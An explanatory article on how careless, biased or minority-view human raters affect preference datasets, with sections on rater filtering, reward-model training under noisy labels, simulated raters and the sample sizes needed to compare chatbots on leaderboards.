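Six labels are still weak evidence about either rater, since someone guessing at random would match the ranking on at least five of six pairs 11% of the time. In a task about which university was more attractive, the method even flagged someone who had judged only one pair. The 10% target applies to the flagged group as a whole, so each person in it isn't necessarily 90% likely to be biased.

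The interface can also cause one-sided clicking. In a task about image quality, every rater the method flagged for choosing only one side had chosen the left. Xu and colleagues checked the platform and found that the left button was selected by default, which made it easy for lazy raters to submit an answer without choosing one. Removing the default would prevent some of these labels.

### Careless, or in the minority?

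Position bias is fairly easy to recognise when items are randomly assigned to sides, because a sincere preference doesn't depend on where an item appears. Disagreement with other raters is much harder to interpret, because a rater who disagrees with the majority may be careless, or may have looked closely and hold a minority view.

Removing raters for low agreement can remove careful ones, because careful people can disagree a great deal. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate chatbots' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were keen, had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, still ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across five qualities, including reasoning and organisation, and four pairs of chatbots, so a filter for low agreement could have removed any of them. *Whose Gold?*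 (2026) reports that the two screened experts who judged each pair in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. With only two experts per pair, there is no majority to show which expert is unusual.

Golden questions avoid this problem only if careful people of every outlook would give the expected answers. In an invented example, 20 of 100 careful raters hold a minority view about what makes an answer good. They match the researchers' golden answers 70% of the time, while the other 80 match them 95% of the time. The table shows the results at different pass marks on ten golden questions.

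| Pass mark | Coin-flippers who pass | Minority-view raters who pass | Minority's share of the raters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 85% | 18% |
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 65% | 14% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 38% | 9% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 15% | 4% |

A pass mark of eight keeps about 8 of the 20 minority-view raters and 79 of the other 80, so the minority's share falls from 20% to about 9%. A lower pass mark keeps more minority-view raters but also many more raters who answer at random.

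This can change the result. Suppose that on one contested pair, 60% of the larger group and 10% of the minority prefer answer A. All 100 raters would split 50–50, but the raters who pass at eight out of ten would favour A by 56% to 44%. The filter would create this lead without removing any noise, because nobody in this example was careless.

Asking more golden questions makes the problem worse. With 40 questions and the same 80% pass mark (32 correct), only 11% of the minority-view raters would pass, and their share of the remaining raters would fall to about 3%. This happens because a longer test measures agreement with the researchers more precisely, and here that agreement depends on the rater's outlook.

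Majority voting discards the less popular opinion on each item, as Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues point out in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023). Removing a rater for frequent disagreement also discards the labels on which she agreed with everyone else.

### What filters did to two real datasets

To measure this damage, researchers need data in which someone has already identified the bad raters by other means. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and found two they could use.

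| Dataset | Task | Raters | Known spammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Judge 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale | 123 | 19 (15%) |
| MTurk survey | Answer 16 questions about crowdwork on a seven-point scale | 207 | 40 (19%) |

In both, every rater answered every question. The original researchers had identified the spammers from several sources, including attention checks, manual review and data such as working times. Fleisig and colleagues then asked whether filters that see only the answers could find the same people. They ranked the raters by each of these methods and removed them one by one, starting with the lowest score:

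- **MACE** estimates the probability that a rater gives the correct answer. It assumes that each question has one, and that a rater who isn't giving it draws from a personal set of habitual answers.
- **CrowdTruth** scores a rater by her agreement with other raters and with their combined answer. Disagreement counts for less on questions that divide everyone.
- **Cohen's kappa**, averaged over all the other raters, is a plain agreement filter.
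- **Random removal** served as a baseline.

The filters were poor at finding spammers. On the MTurk survey, none classified raters more accurately than a rule that removes nobody, which is about 81% accurate because 81% of the raters were genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat that rule when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and accuracy was highest at 2–4%. Removing 2–4% means removing at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain.

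As the filters removed more people, the remaining answers became more alike. Fleisig and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if everyone gives the same answer to a question and highest if the answers are spread evenly. It generally fell under all three filters, fastest under CrowdTruth, but not when people were removed at random. The standard deviation of the answers fell under all three filters on the MTurk survey, but only under CrowdTruth on DICES-350.

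Removing people who click at random should also narrow the spread of answers, so a narrower spread isn't necessarily a distortion. Comparing the filtered answers with those of the known genuine raters gives stronger evidence. If the filters had mainly removed spammers, the average answer to each question would have moved closer to the genuine raters' average. Instead, it eventually moved further away under every method. On the MTurk survey, the gap changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of raters, and then it grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods did. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that such filters work best when they remove fewer than 5% of raters.

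The filters failed partly because they were better at detecting random answers than the patterns real spammers produced. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random, all three filters detected them fairly well. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, only MACE detected them, and only on DICES-350. Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than those of genuine raters.

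In a preference task, a rater who always clicks left on randomly placed items will match the fitted scores about half the time, like someone choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer may agree with the majority more often than a careful rater does, and an agreement filter would then keep them. However, neither dataset contained preferences between two items, and the 5% limit may not apply to a project with more spammers or clearer questions. Fleisig and colleagues also acknowledge that the spammer labels may contain mistakes.

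### Removing inconsistent raters

Inconsistency might seem a fairer reason to remove a rater than disagreement with the majority, since someone can hold a minority view consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains their 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful a request to a chatbot is. The researchers used a program to find similar requests that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

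| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Typical (median) rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These figures overstate how often people changed their minds. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same chatbot answer. In the rest, the rater had scored two different answers, nearly always to the same request, and one may have been better. The overall rate is also uncertain. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and PRISM does not explain the difference.

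The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent and expected different ratings for the other four, for example because one request about animal cruelty was more graphic. The 240 inconsistencies count large gaps on all seven pairs, and about two-thirds come from the four where a gap was expected. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for a plan to do much the same thing. Even the equivalence is debatable, since one of two requests about finding weaknesses in an app specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for "detailed steps", which could matter to a careful rater.

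The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a person scored identical answers from the same chatbot to the same message at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
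| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases by judging whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, so they predictably called all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges non-attitudes. A misclick or inattention could produce the same scores. Some of the messages also depended on the conversation before them, which may have differed between the two occasions. Because the set contains only inconsistent scores, it can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

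For the filtering test, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme. Raters with below-median ratios rated requests an average of 13.2 points more harmful than raters with above-median ratios did. Removing the high-ratio raters reversed the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" for 18.6% of requests.

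This shows that a filter can change the conclusions drawn from a safety dataset, but not that the new verdicts are better. The stricter raters were more uniform within themes, but they weren't necessarily right. A rater who distinguishes between mild and serious privacy violations will have a higher ratio than one who gives every privacy request 90, even though the first rater may have thought harder about the requests.

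The researchers also removed about half of the raters and used small samples, repeatedly drawing five people for each request and taking a majority vote. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the low-ratio half and 11 when they drew only from the high-ratio half. Drawing from a random half might have changed some verdicts too, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the 18.6% is due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call any benefit to trained models an open question.

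They also found no clear group of bad raters to remove. Inconsistency ratios varied smoothly from person to person, so any cutoff would separate some raters with nearly the same ratio. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation.

### Rules that limit the damage

Researchers should write down their exclusion rules before they see the results. Someone who tries several filters and cutoffs may unintentionally settle on the one that favours her own model. Each rule should specify the evidence for removing a rater, the cutoff, and the minimum number of labels required, so that nobody is removed for a single click.

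The rule for removing raters should rest on more than agreement. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding golden questions and information such as working time, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that a person review each case before excluding anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. That is enough to raise suspicion but not to confirm it, because a rater whose true self-consistency is 85% will still score below 75% on 20 repeats about 7% of the time. Researchers can also help raters before removing them. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues mainly gave raters further guidance during the work.

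Giving inattentive raters less weight is often better than removing them. In another invented example, 100 raters are fully attentive and 50 attend to 70% of items. Removing the 50 leaves the labels of 100 attentive raters. For detecting a small lead, keeping everyone at equal weight is as useful as having about 121 attentive raters, and weighting each rater by attentiveness is as useful as having about 124. Removal helps only when raters contribute almost nothing. If the 50 answered at random, keeping them at equal weight would make the data only as useful as labels from 67 attentive raters.

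*Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) gives a reason to distrust strict removal. Saupe simulated image ratings with known true quality, then added raters who clicked at random. The strictest standard filter produced the results furthest from the true quality because it also rejected many reliable raters. It still looked the most robust, since the random clickers barely changed its results. The two most accurate methods gave unreliable raters less weight instead of removing them, but other down-weighting methods did no better than ordinary removal.

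Weighting raters by agreement can still disadvantage a minority. The next table uses the same 100 careful raters and contested pair, and adds a version that weights each rater by the share of golden answers they match.

| Treatment | Minority's share of the total weight | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 20% | 50% |
| Weighted by golden answers | 16% | 52% |
| Pass mark of 8 of 10 | 9% | 56% |

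A project that published only the last row would report a lead that depends entirely on the filter. Researchers should therefore report the result with and without exclusions, the number of people each rule removed and, if known, how those people differed from the other raters. The choice of rule matters little if the two results agree, but if they differ, researchers should look at the contested pairs before deciding which to trust.

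Others can repeat this comparison only if the published data include the excluded labels and an anonymous code for each rater. *Whose Gold?* points out that HelpSteer2 was released with combined scores and no rater codes. Fleisig and colleagues had to set aside several of their 22 datasets because the original researchers no longer had the spammers' answers.

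## Training models on the labels

After excluding some raters, developers train a reward model on the remaining labels, some of which will still be wrong. Random errors weaken what the model learns, but if the errors are consistently biased in one direction, the model learns something false.

### How random answering flattens the scores

A rater who answers at random on 30% of items will give the opposite of her considered answer on half of those, or 15% of all items. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the flip rate, η, and shows that ordinary training makes a reward model reproduce the percentages in the labels, flips included. The table gives the resulting leads when raters attend to 70% of items.

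| True preference for A | Share of labels for A | True lead | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

The model still learns the correct order, but not how strong each preference is. A 99-to-1 preference should have 3.3 times the lead of an 80-to-20 one, but the learned lead is only 1.9 times as large. No learned lead can exceed 1.73, because even a unanimous preference appears as 85% in the labels.

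If all leads shrank by the same factor, developers could easily correct for it. They usually train a chatbot to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so if the scores were halved, they could halve the penalty too. Uneven shrinkage is worse because it changes which trade-offs look worthwhile. For example, a habit of phrasing might improve every answer by the 80-to-20 lead but sometimes introduce a fault that lowers the score by the 99-to-1 lead. Under the true scores, the habit is a net improvement only if the fault occurs less than 30% of the time, but under the learned scores that limit rises to 53%.

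Random answering also makes the leads inconsistent with each other. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of 2.77 over C. With random answering, the labels imply that A leads B by 0.90, B leads C by 0.90 and A leads C by 1.44. No set of scores fits all three, because the first two leads add up to 1.80.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose inattentive raters always pick the longer answer instead of choosing at random. If attentive raters give 70% of the labels and 60% of them prefer the short answer, it gets only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of all labels. The next table shows how often the short answer would win a majority of the labels on this invented pair.

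| Labels on the pair | Coin flips when inattentive | Longer answer when inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% | 21% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

More labels correct the first kind of error and make the second kind more certain.

Even labels chosen at random can distort the scores if users pay more attention to some items than others. Cai and Li suggest that users may read long, detailed answers less carefully. Random labels would then weaken the measured preference for the better answer more when both answers are long than when both are short, and the reward model would underrate differences in quality among long answers.

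### Fifty raters per pair

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared crowd labels with labels from a program. A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. The program always chose the clip with the higher official reward for the task. It never labelled two clips as tied in the first round, where the researchers compared the two kinds of label directly.

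In each of ten rounds, the researchers picked 200 pairs of clips after the robot had practised. Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good or answer "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, with a target of 0.5 for a tie. If the most common answer was "cannot tell", the researchers dropped the pair, which removed up to 27 of the 200 pairs in a round. They trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs. In all, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

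The table shows the official reward the robot collected as a share of what a robot trained directly on that reward collected. Each cell gives the figure for crowd labels first, then the figure for the program's labels.

| Stage | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Main training, up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
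| Main training, after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Crowd labels gave better results than the program's labels at the very start, when the robot's movements were mostly random and both kinds of label covered the same clips. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd marking some pairs as ties, while the program named a winner however small the difference was. The crowd and the program agreed on only 58% of the running pairs, yet the running robots trained on each set of labels did almost equally well, so labels can differ a lot with little effect on the result.

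After the last round, the program's labels gave better results than the raters' labels on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a robot once its movements are close to the goal. But the raters agreed with each other far more by then, with Fleiss' kappa rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Random answering also has very little effect on the most common answer among 50 people. The gap in the last round therefore probably comes from something the raters had in common, such as overlooking a detail that the official reward counts, or caring about something it leaves out.

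The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers scored every robot by the same official reward that produced the program's labels. That reward is itself imperfect. The robot trained to walk from crowd labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground, yet it earned 80% as much reward as the robot trained directly on the reward.

### Why clear pairs may teach less

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs on which raters agree. They trained models on 100 pairs from the first round, chosen for the highest agreement, for the lowest agreement, or at random.

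| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The high-agreement pairs did worse than random ones on two tasks and about the same on the third, where the difference was within one standard deviation. The test is limited because only 173 pairs were usable, so 27 of them appeared in both the top and the bottom hundred. Only about 30 pairs per task had even moderate agreement, and the test covers only the first round.

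One likely reason is that a reward model soon learns all it can from clear pairs. In ordinary training, each label moves the scores in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model already gives that label. That factor is 0.5 if the model gives both answers equal probability, but only 0.01 if it already gives the label a probability of 99%. A model trained on a hundred clips of a standing robot next to a fallen one would learn the same thing about falling from each clip and nothing about gait.

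Answers on close pairs also give more information about the size of a lead. The table shows Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer narrows an estimate, relative to an evenly split pair judged by attentive raters.

| True split | All raters attentive | Raters attend to 70% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

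When one item in a pair is clearly better, very few labels are enough to identify it. But if some workers answer at random, the labels give almost no information about how much better it is, because careless clicks on the worse item far outnumber sincere votes for it.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) reports a related result with simulated trainers. Programs learning tasks such as Pacman or blood-sugar control usually learned faster when they got feedback on the actions where their uncertainty was highest. A learner's uncertainty differs from disagreement among raters, who may split over a pair because both clips show meaningless flailing. That could explain why the lowest-agreement pairs did worst.

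Cai and Li suggest that very clear pairs can harm training. After removing the least attentive users, they trained a model on simulated votes between two chatbots, and they report the best result when the stronger chatbot won 74% of the time rather than 98%. But the trained model beat its starting version 64% of the time in both cases, so any harm was small.

### Adding errors on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect a language model. They used a large reward model to generate the "true" preferences, corrupted a chosen share of them, then used DPO to train a smaller model to summarise posts or hold a conversation. They measured the win rate, which is how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's output to the same model's output before DPO.

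When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. For pairs with a clear answer, a flip rate of 30% corresponds to raters who attend to only 40% of items and guess on the rest, and 45% to raters who attend to 10%. Training can therefore tolerate a moderate amount of random answering if there are enough labels.

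Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, with GPT-5 as the judge. They flipped labels in two existing datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. With ordinary DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by a further 9 to 11. The datasets already contained errors, so the actual error rates were higher than the share of labels flipped. If 20% of labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 44% wrong.

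Neither study tested a shared bias, such as a habit of choosing longer answers, which could do more damage at the same error rate.

### Removing or flipping doubtful labels

Gao and colleagues also tried dropping pairs whose two answers had similar true scores. This improved the trained model when the simulated errors fell mainly on those pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help when the errors were spread evenly over all pairs, and the strictest filter made the model worse in every case.

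This seems to contradict Metcalf and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues had only one label per pair. If 60% of people prefer A, a single label is wrong 40% of the time, while the majority of 50 labels is wrong less than 10% of the time. Dropping close pairs therefore removes many errors when each pair has one label, but mostly removes useful information when each pair has 50. The filter also relied on the true scores, which a real project doesn't have.

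Projects often use other AI models to find doubtful labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods by training Llama 3-8B on four datasets and scoring the trained model's answers with a separate reward model. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the average score was lower than with no cleaning. One method raised the average score on all four datasets. It removed a pair when at least four of six public reward models disagreed with its label.

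Flipping those labels instead of removing them lowered the score on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many greetings and vague questions. In these pairs neither answer is clearly better, so a flipped label is no more informative than the original.

Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20–30% of the data works best, but in four of the eight combinations of method and dataset they tested, removing only 10% gave the highest average score. They also report how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied against the one trained on uncleaned data. Counting ties inflates this figure, because two identical models that tied 30% of the time would each score 65%.

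Flipping can work if the flagged labels are nearly always wrong. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human judges agreed with the flipped label 57–61% of the time when a single older reward model chose the flips, and 92% of the time when a two-model filter did. At 57%, 43 of every 100 flips would introduce an error. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that flipping every label that a model disputed, about a quarter of one dataset and a fifth of another, raised win rates from 51.0% to 55.7% and from 59.4% to 60.2%.

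All these filters favour labels that existing reward models would have given, as do golden questions chosen by a reward model. Another reward model with the same biases will then score the result as an improvement.

Cai and Li filtered people instead of pairs. They simulated 400 users with 50 votes each, estimated each user's attentiveness from the votes and dropped the least attentive fifth. The win rate rose by between one and six points in all four of their main tests. In two of these tests, attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 75%. The arithmetic for combining votes on a single pair implies that dropping the lowest fifth of such users would lose about 8% of the information, yet the trained models improved. Wrong labels may hurt training more than missing ones do, perhaps because a model can memorise the only label a pair has. But the simulated users all had the same taste,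 so there was no minority view for the filter to remove.

### Training formulas that allow for errors

Developers can also keep every label and change the loss, the formula that training tries to minimise. If labels flip at rate η, the probability of a label in favour of A is

(1 − η)σ(Δ) + η(1 − σ(Δ))

where Δ is A's lead and σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A. Apart from a constant, Wang and colleagues' loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With η set to 0.15, labels that favour A 71% of the time produce a lead of 1.39, as they should. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers was the same correction, with a flip rate of 5%.

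The correction also reduces the influence of surprising labels. Suppose the model scores A 4 points below B, but the label favours A. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.98 under the ordinary loss and 0.05 under the corrected loss with η = 0.2, so the label has almost no effect after the correction.

The table shows the effect on win rates when the researchers flipped none of the labels and when they flipped 40%.

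| Model and task | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue | 85.4% → 69.8% | 90.8% → 85.6% |
| Llama, summaries | 72.2% → 56.1% | 86.3% → 77.2% |
| Qwen, dialogue | 75.4% → 58.2% | 83.4% → 73.0% |
| Qwen, summaries | 73.9% → 54.5% | 84.6% → 71.3% |

The corrected loss's performance fell less as noise increased, but it was also up to 14 points ahead before the researchers flipped any labels. IPO, a loss with no term for flipped labels, did just as well on the unaltered Llama summaries (86.5%). Some of the gain may therefore come from other properties of the loss.

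Each correction depends on an assumption about the errors. Two older methods, cDPO and rDPO, need the flip rate itself. For the tests in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), the researchers gave rDPO the true rate, which they knew because they had flipped the labels themselves. They proposed symmetric losses, in which the penalties for a lead of Δ and a lead of −Δ always add up to the same total, C. If L is the penalty, the expected loss with flips is

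(1 − η)L(Δ) + ηL(−Δ) = (1 − 2η)L(Δ) + ηC

Flipped labels only rescale this loss and add a constant, so the best Δ stays the same and training doesn't require knowing η. The drawback is that a model trained with such a loss learns which item is better but not by how much. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the flip probability vary between pairs and estimates it from each pair's features.

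Wang and colleagues need only an upper limit on the flip rate, because they prove that overestimating the noise does no harm. Their proof assumes that every pair has one answer that all careful people would choose, which isn't true when the choice is a matter of taste. The next table shows the result of applying their loss to a pair on which fully attentive raters split 80 to 20.

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference for A | Learned lead |
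|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| 15% | 93% | 2.56 |
| 20% | 100% | No limit |

With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the loss treats every sincere preference for B as a labeling mistake. For questions of taste, developers should estimate the flip rate from golden questions instead of choosing a high value to be safe.

### Simulated raters

Hiring a crowd to test every new training method would be expensive, so researchers often simulate the raters. They then have to decide what counts as a mistake, a tie or a skip. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for training robots from preferences, defines five kinds of imperfect rater, all based on the task's official reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to users who call a single clip good or bad. Each clip has a score from 0 to 1 and counts as good if it scores above 0.5.

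| Behaviour | B-Pref | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain choice | Bradley–Terry probability based on the two rewards | Probability based on the distance from 0.5 |
| Short memory | Later moments count more | Later moments count more |
| Mistake | Reverses the answer with a fixed probability | The same, with a probability of 10% or 20% |
| Skip | Skips when both clips are poor | Loses 10% or 25% of labels at random |
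| Tie | Declares a tie when the rewards are similar | Gives a label of 0.5 when the score is within 0.1 or 0.2 of the pass mark |

Random skips only reduce the amount of data, while B-Pref's skips also remove evidence about poor performance. The skips by Metcalf and colleagues' raters were closer to B-Pref's, since the raters couldn't judge 27 pairs in the first round, when the robot was mostly flailing. Neither kind of skip accounts for a video that fails to load or a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge.

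With a fixed threshold for ties, all simulated raters with the same reward agree on which pairs are equal. Hui and Berberich's workers hardly agreed on this. For text, Gao and colleagues left ties out, arguing that annotators usually cannot declare them, but Arena's voters can and often do.

The short-memory rater is also a poor model of reading. The last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% or 80% of the weight at Kim and colleagues' two settings, but people who read chatbot answers in *Tracing How Annotators Think* skipped more words towards the end. The uncertain rater is even stranger, because at the milder setting it labels a clip with a perfect score "good" only 62% of the time.

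Simulated mistakes are usually independent, which makes them easy to correct by combining raters. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study found in people. Weighting raters by their estimated reliability usually produced better robots than taking a majority vote, especially when reliability varied widely. But matching people's average error rate doesn't reproduce the pattern of their errors. If 15 real raters all miss a robot's stumble, neither a majority vote nor any weighting will recover the right answer.

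A pilot with real raters would make simulations more realistic. Researchers could record how often people skip, declare a tie or contradict themselves on each kind of pair, and simulate answers at those rates. They should also record which raters err on the same pair, so that simulated raters sometimes err together too.

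## Using the labels to evaluate models

Developers can use simulated raters to help choose a training method, but they need real people to find out whether users prefer the new model to the old one. They give both models the same questions, show raters the answers in pairs and count the votes. If raters choose the new model's answer in 440 of 800 comparisons, its win rate is 55%.

A win rate compares only two models. To rank dozens, a site such as Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to all its votes at once, which lets it compare models that have rarely been paired. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing. Multiplying them gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, or a predicted win rate of 69%. Arena has fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it, according to *Dropping Just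 a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

When labels are used to evaluate models, no later test will expose errors in them, whereas developers who train on bad labels may still notice the problem when they test the finished chatbot. Small biases also matter more in evaluation. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 52% of the time, B writes longer answers, and 5% of votes come from people who always pick the longer answer (all invented figures). A's share falls to 0.95 × 52% = 49.4%, which puts B ahead on a leaderboard. In training, the same votes would move A's Bradley–Terry lead by only 0.1.

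### How many judgements a comparison needs

Random answering does not favour either model, but it makes a real difference harder to detect. If δ is the lead over 50%, the number of independent judgements needed is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

For a test at the 5% level, which has a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equal models, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a 55% win rate, researchers therefore need (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.05²) = 784 judgements.

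If raters attend to a share θ of items and choose at random on the rest, the lead shrinks from δ to θδ and the required sample size n grows in proportion to 1/θ². With θ = 0.7, the 55% win rate falls to 53.5% and n rises to about 1,600. If raters attended to half of the items, n would be four times what it is with full attention.

| True win rate | All raters attentive | Raters attend to 70% of items |
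|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 196 | 400 |
| 70% | 49 | 100 |

These numbers are valid only if each judgement is independent evidence about the models, and several votes on the same pair are not. If ten people judge the two candle-wax answers, we learn a lot about that pair but little about how the models handle other questions.

In a hypothetical evaluation, model A gets 77% of the votes on half of the questions and 33% on the other half, for an average of 55%. The correlation between two people's votes on the same pair of responses is then about 0.2. Collecting m votes per pair multiplies the number of judgements needed by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.2. With ten votes per pair, researchers would need about 2,200 judgements on 220 pairs to get the same evidence as from single votes on 784 pairs. Even with unlimited votes per pair, they would need at least 157 pairs.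 Researchers need repeated votes to measure agreement, but they should spend most of the budget on new questions.

Votes from the same person can also resemble each other, and researchers cannot always check for this in public data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses Arena votes that do not identify the voter and treats each vote as coming from a separate user, although one person may have cast several.

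### How large the leads usually are

Lee calculated the leads between pairs of models on Arena and on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts. The table shows how many judgements it would take to detect each lead with 90% power, which is about a third more than it would take with 80% power.

| Position among pairs of models | Arena lead over 50% | Judgements | MT-Bench lead over 50% | Judgements |
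|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (close) | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| Median | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |

Most of these comparisons are easy, but developers usually need an evaluation when two models are close, such as a new version and its predecessor. In the six Arena pairs with a lead of ten points or less, the median lead was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 judgements to detect. The lead was also ten points or less in 14% of the image comparisons Lee examined and 41% of the code comparisons.

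Lee argues that fixed prompts make differences between models easier to detect, because win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. This evidence is weak. Nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so its win rate could only be 0% or 100%. MT-Bench had several votes per prompt, and averaging them reduces the variation even if its prompts are just as diverse. MT-Bench's leads were also smaller at all three points in the table, although the two sets contain different pairs of models.

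Lee also suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, which implies a full study of about 731 judgements. But the pilot's 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the true win rate could be from 42% to 70%. A pilot this small can reveal a large lead but is too imprecise to set the sample size for a close comparison. Researchers should instead choose the smallest lead that would affect their decision and plan the study to detect it.

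### Careless and hostile votes

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they could remove from a leaderboard before its top model changed. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. On Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough. In a set of 50,000, that would be one or two votes.

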